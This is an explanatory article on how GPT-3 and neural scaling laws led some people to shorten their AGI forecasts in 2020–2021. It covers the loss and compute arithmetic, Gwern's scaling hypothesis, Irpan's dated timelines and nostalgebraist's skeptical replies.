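# How GPT-3 and neural scaling laws were used to argue that AGI would come sooner

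## GPT-3, loss and compute: the background to the argument

In 2020 and 2021, some people concerned with AI safety began to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at nearly all intellectual work, sooner than they had before. They based much of their reasoning on GPT-3, a language model that the AI company OpenAI described in May 2020, and the rest on neural scaling laws, formulas that describe how a network's error falls as its builders make it larger or train it on more data with more computing power. These formulas had held over a very wide range of sizes. If they continued to hold, and if lower error brought broader ability, then AI developers might cover much of the remaining distance to AGI by paying for bigger models. Other people saw little reason to change their forecasts based on the same evidence.

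### Next-token prediction and loss

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every piece of text that might come next. These pieces, called tokens, are short words, parts of longer words, or punctuation marks. During training, an algorithm compares the model's probabilities with the token that actually came next, then adjusts the network slightly to make that token more probable. Ordinary web pages and books can serve as training material without anyone labeling them, because the text already includes the next token.

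Loss measures how far off a model's predictions are. For a single token, it is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right token, so a perfect prediction has a loss of zero. If the model gave the right token a probability of 0.1, the loss is −ln(0.1) = 2.30 nats, or 3.32 bits with logarithms to base 2 (one nat is about 1.44 bits). If it gives the following token a probability of 0.5, the loss there is 0.69 nats, and the average over the two tokens is 1.50 nats. Research papers report this kind of average over a large body of text held back from training. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so a model that gave every token the same probability would have a loss of about 10.8 nats.

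No model can reach zero loss on real text, because text is partly unpredictable. After the words "she was born in the month of", even an ideal predictor has to divide its probability among several months. The loss that an ideal predictor would still have is called the irreducible loss, and better models can reduce only the rest. In *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020) estimated the irreducible loss for images and video, but they could not get a meaningful estimate for natural language, even with GPT-3's results.

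### Parameters, compute and the size of GPT-3

A model's size usually means its number of parameters, which are the adjustable numbers in the network. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that training takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOPs).

A simple rule connects these quantities. When a model processes a token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOP per parameter. Training then needs a backward pass, in which the computer works out how the loss would change if each parameter, and each intermediate value inside the network, were slightly different. These two calculations each cost about as much as the forward pass, so the backward pass adds 4 FLOP. The total is 6:

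training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The rule leaves out some operations, mainly part of the attention mechanism, which the network uses to relate tokens to one another. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced GPT-3, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) estimated that these operations typically made up less than 10% of the total for the models they compared.

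GPT-3 has about 175 billion parameters, and OpenAI trained it on about 300 billion tokens. Multiplying the product of these numbers by six gives an estimate of its training compute, 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP. Scaling-law papers often use a larger unit, the petaflop/s-day (PF-day), which is the work a machine does in a day at 10¹⁵ operations a second, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Training GPT-3 took about 3,640 PF-days, so a single machine running at that speed would have needed almost ten years.

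Brown and colleagues trained seven smaller models alongside it on the same number of tokens. With the tokens fixed, compute grows in step with the parameter count:

| Model | Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) | PF-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 Small | 125 million | 2.25 × 10²⁰ | 2.6 |
| GPT-3 XL | 1.3 billion | 2.38 × 10²¹ | 27.5 |
| GPT-3 13B | 12.9 billion | 2.31 × 10²² | 268 |
| GPT-3 | 174.6 billion | 3.14 × 10²³ | 3,640 |

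OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens from a collection of about 499 billion, and the two figures are sometimes confused. Training covered less than half of the filtered web crawl that supplied most of the text, but went through Wikipedia more than three times.

### Power laws

A power law is a relation in which multiplying one quantity by a fixed factor always multiplies the other by a fixed factor. In the power law that Kaplan and colleagues fitted, doubling the number of parameters multiplies the loss by about 0.95 if there is enough data, whether the model grows from one million parameters to two million or from one billion to two billion. Ten doublings, roughly a thousandfold increase, multiply the loss by about 0.6.

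On ordinary axes, such a curve drops steeply and then flattens. Researchers usually plot it on logarithmic axes, where each equal step is a multiplication by ten (an order of magnitude, or OOM). A power law is a straight line on these axes, and its slope gives the exponent. People in this debate who said the curves were not bending meant that the line stayed straight, so the latest tenfold increase had cut the loss by the same proportion as the one before it. The cuts still shrink in absolute terms, while each tenfold increase is ten times as large as the last. Where there is an irreducible loss, only the part above it can follow a straight line indefinitely, so the total loss must eventually level off.

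### AGI, transformative AI and timelines

OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Other definitions emphasize the range of intellectual tasks a system can perform and leave out the economic test.

Some forecasters preferred to predict the arrival of transformative AI (TAI) rather than AGI. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some background on our views regarding advanced artificial intelligence*, introduced the term at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, to mean AI that brings about a change at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. TAI is defined by its effect on the world, whereas AGI is defined by what a system can do, a distinction that the AI Alignment Forum's *Transformative AI* entry also draws. Karnofsky meant TAI to be the more inclusive term. A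 set of systems that automated most scientific research might qualify even if they lacked many ordinary human abilities. Muehlhauser (2019), in *What Open Philanthropy means by “transformative AI”*, wrote that most people who came across the definition misunderstood it.

In this literature, a timeline is a forecast of when AGI or TAI will arrive, usually given as a probability distribution over years. A median of 2050 means a 50% chance of arrival by that year, which still leaves a fair chance of arrival much earlier or much later. Shortening a timeline means moving probability towards earlier years.

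Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, built a forecasting model around how much compute it would take to train a transformative model with present-day knowledge. According to *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* (Kokotajlo, 2021), she first assigns probabilities to different amounts of compute. She then converts those amounts into dates using assumptions about how fast compute gets cheaper, how much more developers will spend and how quickly their methods improve. Anyone whom GPT-3 persuades that less compute would be enough therefore gets an earlier date, even if their other assumptions stay the same.

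### The sequence of events, 2020–2021

Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, published the scaling-law paper in January 2020, before GPT-3. They trained language models with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters, not counting those that encode tokens and their positions. All the main results concern the Transformer, the network design that GPT-3 also uses. Loss fell as a power law in each of model size, amount of data and compute, as long as the other two were not limiting performance. Details such as the network's depth or width mattered little by comparison. They saw no flattening at the largest scales they tested, though they noted that the trend must flatten before the loss reaches zero.

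GPT-3 followed in May. It had more than a hundred times the 1.5 billion parameters of its predecessor, GPT-2, and ten times as many as any earlier language model that uses all its parameters on every token. Brown and colleagues found that the relation between loss and compute continued for two more orders of magnitude with only small deviations. The purpose of their paper, however, was to test few-shot learning, also called in-context learning. A user puts some examples of a task in the prompt, such as English sentences with their French translations, and then adds a new case for the model to complete. This leaves the model's parameters unchanged, whereas the established method, fine-tuning, changed them and typically needed thousands of labelled examples or more for each task. GPT-3's prompt had room for 2,048 tokens, usually enough for 10 to 100 examples. With these examples, GPT-3 matched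 fine-tuned systems on some tests and fell well short on others.

On June 11, 2020, OpenAI announced in *OpenAI API* that outsiders could apply to join a private beta and use GPT-3 models through an online interface. By July, selected users were posting stories, songs and working web-page layouts that GPT-3 had generated. Sam Altman, who led OpenAI, called the excitement "way too much" (quoted in *MIT Technology Review*, *OpenAI’s new language generator GPT-3 is shockingly good—and completely mindless*, 2020).

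Until OpenAI removed the waiting list in November 2021, most people could judge GPT-3 only from what others chose to show them. Dale (2020), in *GPT-3*, a review of the model's commercial uses, pointed out that many of the impressive demonstrations came from running a prompt several times and keeping the best result. Published samples from 2020 are therefore good evidence of what GPT-3 could sometimes produce, but much weaker evidence of what it usually produced.

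In *The Scaling Hypothesis* (Branwen, 2020), the independent writer Gwern Branwen, a heavy user of GPT-3, argued that simple networks, given enough varied data and compute, might be all that general intelligence requires. GPT-3 had changed his mind about scaling. Based on earlier large models, he had thought that the curves had already started to bend and that further scaling might be hard to justify by 100 billion parameters.

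Two more OpenAI papers found power laws in other settings. In October 2020, Henighan and colleagues reported them, with an added constant for the irreducible loss, in models of images, video, paired images and text, and mathematical problems. In *Scaling Laws for Transfer* (February 2021), Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues examined how far learning on one kind of data helps with another. They took models already trained on English text, trained them further on Python code, and calculated how much extra Python a model trained from scratch would have needed to do as well. This amount also followed a power law when Python was scarce.

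In March 2021, Daniel Kokotajlo published his post on twelve orders of magnitude. He imagined that computers had become a trillion times faster in 2016, so that developers whose largest projects used about 10²³ FLOP could have used 10³⁵. These are round figures, and 10³⁵ FLOP is about 320 billion times GPT-3's actual 3.14 × 10²³. Kokotajlo asked how likely it was that, with the faster computers, developers would have built transformative AI by the end of 2020. People with very different timelines could then compare their estimates of that one probability.

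### The steps of the argument

The argument that GPT-3 meant AGI would come sooner depends on five claims. They rest on different kinds of evidence, and one can accept some and reject others. For instance, loss might keep falling as predicted while models still lack some ability that AGI requires. Cheap compute would bring AGI sooner only if using more of it produced the necessary abilities.

1. **The curves continue.** Loss goes on falling along the same lines at sizes and budgets far beyond GPT-3's.
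2. **They hold for other data.** Similar laws for images, video and mathematics, together with transfer from text to code, indicate that the pattern is a general feature of learning by prediction and no peculiarity of English web text.
3. **GPT-3 shows general ability.** Few-shot learning is evidence that lower loss brings flexible skills for which nobody trained the model specifically.
4. **More scale is affordable.** GPT-3 was cheap by the standards of governments and large companies, so somebody could pay for a much larger successor.
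5. **The amount needed lies within reach.** Training AGI or TAI would take no more compute than falling prices and growing budgets could supply within a few decades. Comparisons with the human brain and Kokotajlo's trillionfold thought experiment are two ways of estimating that amount.

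## The case that scale might be enough

Falling loss matters to AGI forecasts only if it brings new abilities. Gwern Branwen tried to explain why lower loss should do so in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay he began after GPT-3 appeared and kept adding to through 2020. He recalled that in the 2000s the idea of reaching intelligence by building bigger networks had seemed like numerology, because nobody had a general algorithm that could use the extra computing power. By 2020 he thought the people he had doubted were right.

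The essay ranges widely, but its central argument comes down to six premises:

1. Loss keeps falling predictably as models grow.
2. Human writing carries traces of most of what people know. Writers rely on logic, causality, history and the permanence of objects, usually without spelling any of it out.
3. Easy patterns run out. Once a model has learned spelling, vocabulary and grammar, it can lower its loss further only by capturing the facts and reasoning behind the text.
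4. A large enough network, given enough varied data, will learn these deeper regularities and won't stop at memorization and shortcuts.
5. A model that predicted text as well as people do would have to understand what they understand.
6. Much larger models are affordable.

If all six hold, the main thing still needed for AGI is bigger training runs. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, who rejected this conclusion, laid out much the same argument in steps in *larger language models may disappoint you [or, an eternally unfinished draft]*, starting with the claim that more compute and data would keep lowering the loss. He credited versions of the argument to Gwern and to another writer, bmk.

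The second premise has a long history. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* traces it to Alan Turing, who noted that almost any challenge for a machine can take the form of text. A single measure of how well a system produces human-like text could therefore test it across a wide range of subjects. Next-token prediction is also closely related to compression. A model that predicts text with a loss of 2 bits per character can compress that text to about 2 bits per character. Some researchers had long suspected that much of intelligence consists of finding the patterns that make such compression possible.

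### From letter frequencies to reasoning

Gwern explains the third premise by following a model through training and asking at each stage what it still gets wrong. He gives the loss in bits per character because tokens don't correspond to anything intuitive. The figures in *The Scaling Hypothesis* are illustrative. He based them on watching small networks that predicted one character at a time, rather than on GPT-3's training.

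| What the model has learned | Loss (bits per character) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 | Random bytes |
| How often each letter and the space occur | about 5 | Gibberish made of letters and digits |
| Words, punctuation, plurals and possessives | 3–4 | Correct spelling without meaning |
| Which words tend to occur near each other | under 3 | "Jefferson" makes "Washington" more likely |
| How words combine into sentences | about 2 | Sentences start to make sense |
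| Consistent pronouns, imitation of genres | 1–2 | A few sentences at a time sound human |
| *People doing the same task* | *about 0.7* | |

The first figure is 8 bits because a byte has 256 possible values, and log₂(256) = 8. Progress is fast at this stage because every character gives the model evidence about letter frequencies. Words take longer to learn, since a dozen samples of text may not include a particular word. At around 2 bits, the model can produce "Jefferson was President after Washington", although it may sometimes reverse the names. Older statistical models, which count short sequences of words, start to fall behind here because they can't reliably close a parenthesis or quotation that opened much earlier.

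After that, the mistakes that matter most to a reader hardly affect the average loss. Gwern's example is the sentence "Janelle ate some ice cream, because she likes sweet things like ice cream." Any reader would notice "he" in place of "she", yet a model that always chose the right pronoun would beat one that guessed at random by less than 0.02 bits per character. Guessing between two pronouns adds one bit of loss, and the sentence has 73 characters, so the difference is 1/73, or about 0.014 bits per character. It would be smaller still in ordinary text, where most sentences don't involve this choice.

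Other errors are rarer. A model may describe a character in a story as alive and, ten sentences later, as dead, or predict that ice cream will melt in a freezer. Gwern estimates that errors like these add less than a ten-thousandth of a bit per character to a model's loss. He concludes that removing the last fractions of a bit requires most of what people call intelligence, because only a model that can follow causes, motives and arguments will avoid such mistakes. He compares these mistakes to human decisions. Almost everyone can pick up a mug or climb stairs, and people differ mainly in rare choices, but a single bad one can put someone in prison.

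This reasoning makes a small improvement in loss potentially important, but it also creates a problem for the fifth premise. Gwern imagines a model that matches a person on *every* string of text. A model could match a person's average loss without doing that. It might have a serious weakness in reasoning but predict names, dates and stock phrases much better than any person, and its advantage on this common material could easily cancel out reasoning errors that each add only a ten-thousandth of a bit to the loss.

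The human figure is also uncertain. Claude Shannon estimated it in 1951 by asking people to guess the next character, and a paper that Gwern quotes gives his estimate as 0.6 to 1.3 bits. The figure of 0.7 is near the bottom of that range. If the true human figure were 1.3, some models in the last stage of the table would already have passed it.

For a more direct comparison, Gwern looked for tests that both people and the GPT models had taken, and found only two with any human figure. Both reported perplexity, which expresses loss as a number of equally likely choices, so a perplexity of 10 means as much uncertainty as a choice among ten equally likely options. On a benchmark of a billion words, GPT-2 scored 43 and people an estimated 12, though that estimate relied on heavy extrapolation. OpenAI didn't test GPT-3 on it because much of the benchmark was in the training data. On LAMBADA, where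 a model has to supply the last word of a passage, GPT-3 scored 3.0 without examples and 1.92 with them. The second score is within the range of 1 to 2 that OpenAI had given for people, but Gwern could find no source for that range. His best guess, in a note to *The Scaling Hypothesis*, was that GPT-3 made about twice the error of a person.

### Why a large network might learn more than shortcuts

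A model could in principle keep lowering its loss by memorizing more text, so the fourth premise needs a reason why it would learn anything else. Gwern suggests one, while noting that the question is heavily debated. He treats a big network as a large collection of smaller possible models, each of which accounts for the data differently. The ones that memorize passages or pick up superficial clues are easy to learn, so they dominate early in training.

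Addition shows how that could change. A network could probably store tens of thousands of worked sums in the space needed for a general method of addition, so at first memorization takes less space. But a large enough body of text contains far more sums than the network can store, so eventually the simplest way to predict them all is to add. Gwern thinks few-shot learning could arise in the same way, because if the training text contains enough slightly different tasks, learning each one separately becomes inefficient, and a general method for working out a new task from its context gives lower loss. On this view, GPT-2 was too small, or was trained on too little data, to learn that method.

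*The Scaling Hypothesis* collects supporting cases from other areas of machine learning under the name "blessings of scale". In video games with program-generated levels, agents trained on hundreds of levels learned them individually and did worse on others, while agents trained on thousands began to cope with levels they had never seen. Researchers trained a robot hand in millions of varied simulations, and its network learned to probe its surroundings and adjust to them without being programmed to. These examples make the fourth premise plausible, but they come from tasks where developers could generate as much varied experience as they liked, and they don't establish how much text a network would need before it learned to reason.

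### The doubts Gwern raised himself

Gwern wrote that the argument from prediction to understanding had never convinced him before GPT-3. It seemed to him like a magic trick that turned some information theory and a human benchmark into intelligence. Computer scientists already knew of algorithms that would solve AI in theory, but some of them would need a computer bigger than the universe. Learning to reason by predicting text might have been similarly impractical.

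He listed several ways it could fail. Text might contain so little evidence of logical reasoning that a model would need more text than exists to learn it. The models might be far too small, or their design might be incapable of abstraction, so that performance would level off no matter how much anyone spent. They might also keep absorbing facts and phrases indefinitely without getting better at thinking.

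He concluded from GPT-3 that none of this had happened. He even thought that recurrent networks, an older design that handles text one step at a time, would probably have worked with enough compute and data, and that the Transformer's main advantage was efficiency. GPT-3 showed that the Transformer had not leveled off at 175 billion parameters. But his doubt about whether the supply of text would last until a model reasoned as well as a person remained open, since GPT-3 was still well short of that.

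The argument also gave no timetable, so someone could accept all six premises and still have little idea whether AGI was ten or forty years away. Gwern wrote that he knew of nobody who had predicted, in numbers, that these abilities would appear at GPT-3's size. He extended the loss curve to a hypothetical GPT-4 but could not tell what the lower loss would enable it to do. In December 2020 he added that almost no researchers had been willing to predict publicly what models with one, ten or a hundred trillion parameters would be able to do.

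### Strong and weak forms of the hypothesis

Many AI researchers already agreed that compute mattered, but they disagreed about how many new ideas they would also need. *The Scaling Hypothesis* distinguishes two positions on this. According to the *strong* scaling hypothesis, researchers need only find a network design that works well at large sizes and then train ever bigger versions on varied data. Sophisticated behavior would then emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on that data. Gwern attributed this view to OpenAI, particularly Ilya Sutskever and Dario Amodei, then two of its senior researchers.

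The *weak* scaling hypothesis gives invention a larger role. It holds that researchers must find the right algorithms for memory, exploration, planning and other functions, more or less reproducing a mammal's brain one module at a time. They can then scale up each module. On this view, nothing fundamental separates a rat from a human, so a system as generally capable as a rat would be most of the way to human-level intelligence. Compute matters mainly because it helps researchers search for the algorithms.

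Gwern thought DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had not built GPT-3 because it believed the weak hypothesis. As an outsider, he inferred this from its research and public statements. In a note, he attributed this view mainly to Demis Hassabis, who led the company, and said he was unsure about Shane Legg, another founder, who had long forecast AGI for around 2028.

Forecasters who accept the strong hypothesis should watch the price of compute and who is willing to pay for it, because those determine the date of AGI, whereas under the weak hypothesis the date depends on a series of discoveries, whose timing is harder to predict. Even so, Gwern thought DeepMind's approach would probably take only another decade or two if all went well, so the weak hypothesis as he described it still allowed for AGI between 2030 and 2040.

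Google and DeepMind had the hardware, money and staff to follow OpenAI, but he doubted that they believed in scaling enough to do it. In late October 2020, 152 days after GPT-3, he pointed out that nobody else had published a model of the same kind with more than 17 billion parameters.

### How one researcher's forecast moved

Alex Irpan, a machine-learning researcher who works on robotics, published dated forecasts both before and after the argument became prominent. Irpan (2020), in *My AI Timelines Have Sped Up*, defined AGI as an AI system that "matches or exceeds humans at almost all (95%+) economically valuable work". He compared his current forecast with one he had made in 2015, and in January 2024 Irpan (2024) revised it again:

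| | 2015 forecast | August 2020 | January 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of AGI by | 2045 | 2035 | 2028 |
| 25% chance by | not given | not given | 2035 |
| 50% chance by | 2050 | 2045 | 2045 |
| 90% chance by | 2070 | 2070 | 2070 |
| Share of progress due to compute | 50% | 65% | 80% |

The definition is open to interpretation. A LessWrong commenter on *My AI Timelines Have Sped Up* observed that machines may in some sense do most of the work while accounting for little of the money spent on work, and that this might already be true, given how much of farming is automated. Irpan later clarified that AI doing either 95% of everyone's work or all the work of 95% of people would count.

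GPT-3 prompted Irpan to write the 2020 post, but he had changed his forecast before people began trying the model. He described the exact years as a gut feeling. Part of the change was unrelated to scaling. Machine learning had surprised him more often than he thought it should have, so he widened the gap between his 10% and 90% years from 25 years to 35. With the 90% year fixed at 2070, that alone puts the 10% year at 2035. He also thought he had paid too little attention to improvements in research tools.

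Irpan's argument about scale started with the cost of labeling data. In 2015 the most successful systems learned from examples that people had labeled by hand, such as photographs marked "dog" or "cat". A team can define a network ten times larger without hiring ten times as many engineers, but larger networks also need more data. Irpan estimated from two papers on scaling that a network ten times larger would need between four and fifty times as much data. If people had to label all of it, the cost would eventually stop progress. GPT-3 had learned from web pages that nobody had checked sentence by sentence, which suggested that developers could train larger models without paying people to label the data.

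He was also impressed by the range of tasks GPT-3 could attempt, especially writing code, and suspected that many human-like learning behaviors might simply emerge in larger models. He therefore raised his estimate of compute's share of progress to 65%. He reasoned that new ideas depend on the number of researchers, while worldwide demand for computers pays for better hardware, so progress should come faster if it relies more on hardware. He also saw no good reason to rule out that a model a hundred times larger than GPT-3 would be different in kind.

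Irpan then described the most plausible way he could imagine AGI arriving soon. A company builds a useful product on a model at least as large as GPT-3 and spends the revenue on hardware to train a better model, while researchers concentrate on the few methods that benefit from scale. He judged this unlikely because so much had to go right. Language might be unusually well suited to learning without labels, and success there might not carry over to images or other data. Transfer from one task to another had also improved more slowly than he expected. He wrote that GPT-3 alone was no reason to radically change his view of what was possible.

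By January 2024, Irpan thought that all the unlikely parts of this story had happened. ChatGPT had attracted paying users and competitors, and investors were putting billions into hardware. He now remembered the scaling hypothesis as most of the reason for his earlier change of mind, though his 2020 post had presented it as one reason among several.

He also said he had been wrong in 2020 to guess that giving a next-word predictor anything like intent would be extremely difficult. Developers could get most of the way by training it further on examples of instructions and suitable responses. A model with 1.5 billion parameters, tuned this way, outperformed an untuned one with 175 billion. He concluded that something important had been happening at scale, as he had thought, but that he had misjudged how many more ideas people would need to exploit it.

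He nevertheless kept 2045 as the year by which he gave AGI a 50% chance. If scaling continued to work, he expected AGI fairly soon, and if it stopped, the field would need new ideas that could take a long time to find. Better evidence for scaling therefore changed his estimates for the early years more than it changed his 50% year. Most of the text on the internet had already been used for training, so he thought continued progress depended on models producing data good enough to train other models. He expected this to work but could not say when.

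### Other people who changed their expectations

*Developmental Stages of GPTs*, a post from July 2020, suggested that after GPT-3, AI might need fewer further breakthroughs than its author had previously assumed. Expecting fewer breakthroughs to be necessary can shorten a forecast considerably even if hardware improves no faster, because nobody can say how long a missing discovery will take. It is also a shift from something like the weak scaling hypothesis towards the strong one.

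The idea reached more safety researchers over the following year. Shah (2021), in *[AN #156]: the Scaling Hypothesis*, presented it in July to readers of his AI alignment newsletter as a plan for building AGI.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who wrote the thought experiment about a trillion times more compute, continued to publish short timelines. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), he moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. This milestone is the point at which an AGI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. It is narrower than AGI, and the update uses evidence from much later systems, so it can't show whether GPT-3 alone justified a short forecast in 2020.

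### Gwern's review two years later

In May 2022, Gwern concluded in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* that the hypothesis was holding up. Several organizations had built their own models on the scale of GPT-3, and DeepMind and Google Brain were now giving priority to scaling. His earlier doubts about their willingness to follow OpenAI had become outdated in less than two years. He wrote that the scaling curves had still not bent, and he attributed progress in deep learning almost entirely to better hardware and better use of it.

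He also made predictions for the next two years, and later added notes on how some of them had turned out:

| Prediction in May 2022 | Gwern's later note |
|---|---|
| Fear of bad publicity would stop large companies from giving users direct access to powerful models | Wrong, and the most important error |
| Somebody would get around to generating music | Suno and Udio did so |
| Deep learning would take over the analysis of tabular data | Largely true |
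| The largest vision models would resist deliberately misleading images without special methods | Not yet proven; researchers largely dropped the question |
| Models trained continuously would keep learning without special techniques | Research supports it, but developers don't use it in practice |
| A larger version of Gato, DeepMind's general-purpose agent, might or might not generalize remarkably | Unknown; DeepMind turned to building a rival to ChatGPT |

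The error about large companies concerned the same development that Irpan had thought unlikely. ChatGPT's popularity made these companies rush to release their models to the public, and neither he nor Gwern had expected a chat product to have that effect. Gwern maintained that nobody inside or outside OpenAI could have predicted it. Both men were more accurate about how models would improve than about how companies would sell them.

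In these notes, a proponent assesses his own forecasts, and he leaves several without a verdict, including one that self-driving cars would see no major progress. A third party published a separate evaluation in October 2024. Several of the predictions were too vague to grade clearly, and most concerned particular technologies. A good record on them would support the claim that scaling kept producing useful systems, which is much weaker than the claim that it would produce AGI. Gwern acknowledged in 2022 that scaling might disappoint over the next two years, and warned that a war over Taiwan, which makes many of the world's chips, could delay hardware progress enough to rule out AGI by 2029.

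## The case that GPT-3 should have changed forecasts little

Some people read the same papers as Gwern and Irpan and barely changed their forecasts, for two independent reasons. First, GPT-3's loss was close to what the scaling laws predicted, so anyone who already trusted those laws learned little from it. Second, lower loss might keep making the text more fluent without giving language models the abilities they lacked, at least at any size people could afford.

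### How much news GPT-3 contained

One LessWrong commenter, who already put the chance of AGI within 20 years at perhaps 20%, was alarmed by GPT-3 but then decided the alarm was mostly unwarranted. The model was roughly what they would have expected, and they reasoned that if it shortened their forecast, they must have misjudged GPT-2 a year earlier. Another commenter in the same discussion moved from a 50% chance of human-level AGI within 40 years to a 50% chance within 10.

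Gwern also knew the scaling papers, but GPT-3 surprised him because he had doubted that the curves would hold. He explains in *The Scaling Hypothesis* that his doubt came from the results of models such as Google's T5 and Microsoft's Turing-NLG.

An example with invented numbers shows how such different reactions could all be reasonable. Suppose two people agree that AGI has a 30% chance of arriving soon if the loss curve continues and a 10% chance if it bends. If p is the probability that the curve continues, each person's forecast is:

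forecast = p × 30% + (1 − p) × 10%

| Confidence before GPT-3 that the curve would continue | Forecast before | Forecast after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 28% | 30% | 2 points |
| 40% | 18% | 30% | 12 points |

Both people end at 30%, but the one who had doubted the curve changes their estimate six times as much. Neither has made a mistake, because how much someone should have changed their mind in 2020 depended on what they had expected beforehand. The size of the change was therefore not a sign of complacency or panic.

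A real case has much the same structure. In the comments under nostalgebraist's post *GPT-3: a disappointing paper* (2020), one reader's confidence that developers could scale up language models rose from 60% to 90%. The same reader's probability of being within five years of some sort of transformative AI rose from about 20% to 30%. Those figures fit the formula if transformative AI had a one-in-three chance when scaling worked and no chance when it didn't.

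The invented example simplifies the real situation by treating GPT-3 as proof that the curve continues. GPT-3 extended the curve by two orders of magnitude but didn't show whether it would hold for the next two. Someone who was 80% sure after GPT-3 that the curve would hold far enough to matter should have forecast only 26%. The example also keeps the 30% figure fixed, though GPT-3 might reasonably have changed that too, by showing what a model with a given loss could do.

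Gwern argued this last point in a LessWrong discussion in 2021. Another participant had plotted progress on Penn Treebank, a standard test of text prediction, and judged that GPT-3 had arrived only a year or two ahead of the trend. Gwern answered that nobody cared about the prediction score and that people had been surprised by the abilities that came with it. The argument that GPT-3 was expected is therefore strong for its loss but much weaker for its abilities. Someone could have predicted the loss exactly and still have learned something important from using the model.

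### "A disappointing paper"

nostalgebraist wrote his post in late May 2020, immediately after the GPT-3 paper came out. He was no skeptic about language models in general. He used GPT-2 enthusiastically, ran a Tumblr account on which it wrote the posts, and thought it a real advance, because it had shown how much a Transformer gains from size at a time when people didn't know this. Since then other groups had built models with 8, 11 and 17 billion parameters. To him, GPT-3 repeated the lesson with a bigger number.

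He also disliked OpenAI's choice of evidence. Most of it was scores on standard language benchmarks, and GPT-3 did only moderately well on SuperGLUE, a set of tests that researchers had assembled because Transformers had made the previous set too easy. He thought the paper neglected a more remarkable experiment. Brown and colleagues told GPT-3 that the invented word "farduddle" means to jump up and down very fast, and the model used it in a plausible sentence. They tried six such tasks, counted all six as successes, and ran no larger test.

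Daniel Kokotajlo replied that the GPT-2 paper had in effect predicted that a larger version of the same design would have more impressive and more general abilities, and that GPT-3 had confirmed this. nostalgebraist accepted this description but disagreed with him about how much the confirmation mattered.

A commenter called dxu asked what nostalgebraist would have predicted for a model with 175 billion parameters before seeing one, and argued that without a definite answer, calling the results unsurprising was hindsight. nostalgebraist replied that he would have extended the existing trends and expected models fine-tuned for a task to stay well ahead of GPT-3 working from a prompt. dxu also pointed to benchmarks on which performance seemed to jump at the largest size. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, scores hardly changed between 2.6 and 13 billion parameters and then rose at 175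 billion. After looking at the graphs again, nostalgebraist thought the jumps were noise.

The graphs covered only eight model sizes, so they could support either reading. *Predictions for GPT-N*, a post that extended the trends on 63 benchmarks partly by eye, judged that about half of the tested skills would gain little from larger models. These included HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most sensible continuation of a passage, and PIQA, which tests practical knowledge of the physical world. The post expected others, including TriviaQA and arithmetic, to keep improving. One reader objected that several of the flattening scores were already close to human level or to 100%, and that a percentage has to level off somewhere. *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* used S-shaped curves, which build in this leveling off, and guessed that even these were more likely to underestimate future scores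 than to overestimate them.

### From lower loss to greater intelligence

A year later nostalgebraist turned from the paper to the future of scaling. nostalgebraist (2021), in *larger language models may disappoint you [or, an eternally unfinished draft]*, reconstructed the enthusiasts' argument as follows:

1. More compute and data will keep lowering the loss, and nobody needs a new idea to make this happen.
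2. The loss could fall all the way to the irreducible loss, at which point a model would have captured even the hardest patterns in text.
3. A model that had captured every pattern would possess a large share of all human abilities. To predict an advanced mathematics textbook as well as possible, for example, it would need to be able to write one.
4. Lower loss makes models smarter quickly enough to matter.

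He accepted the first three claims but rejected the fourth, which determines whether the others matter to a forecast. AGI might be a few expensive training runs away if ten times more compute makes a model noticeably smarter. But if that improvement takes a hundred more orders of magnitude, nobody will ever see it, even if the first three claims are true. The abilities that matter for AGI might depend on removing the last tiny bit of loss above the irreducible part.

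Gwern's own figures lend this worry some support. If serious reasoning errors add almost nothing to the average loss, small improvements in loss could mean large gains in understanding, as he argued. But in that case, training might also correct nearly all other errors before it corrects those.

In a note for a section he never wrote, nostalgebraist borrowed a geometrical version of the idea from a 2020 paper by Sharma and Kaplan. The variation in the data might be shaped like a pancake, wide in some directions and thin in others. A model would learn the wide directions first, and its loss would fall steadily as it did. If high-level abilities depended on the thin directions, progress towards those abilities might need far more capacity than one would expect from the early part of the loss curve.

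### Whether GPT-3 was smarter than GPT-2

nostalgebraist thought that people believed the fourth claim mainly because GPT-3 seemed so much smarter than GPT-2. He therefore examined the evidence for that impression, beginning with how researchers had measured it.

An experimenter testing whether a mouse can solve a maze puts food at the end to give it a reason to try. A prompt gives a language model no such reason. The model is trained to continue text as its writer would have, even if that writer was ignorant or careless, so it may fail at a task it could do. Larger models are also better at predicting what the author of a prompt wants, so some of their apparent gain in ability may only be a gain in this kind of prediction. He suspected that this was also true of the few-shot results.

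He preferred to test a model after training it further on the task, which is called fine-tuning, and a comparison with a fine-tuned model made him doubt how much scale had added. On most tasks in the GPT-3 paper, GPT-3 with examples in its prompt did about as well as a fine-tuned version of BERT-Large, an older Google model about 500 times smaller. Either GPT-3 had much ability that prompts couldn't bring out, or the extra parameters had added very little. He first wrote that nobody knew which, but he corrected this in November 2021. Researchers had already published P-tuning, a method that uses training to find a good prompt, and it had made GPT models competitive with BERT models of similar size. He knew of no such result for a model as large as GPT-3.

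nostalgebraist's second reason for doubt was the loss function. Raising the probability of the right token from 1% to 2% lowers the loss by 0.69 nats, as much as raising it from 50% to 100%. Training therefore rewards a model most for improving where it is worst. He concluded that a growing model gets slightly better at everything and rarely acquires a skill all at once, and that most of what people admired in GPT-3 therefore already existed in weaker form in much smaller models.

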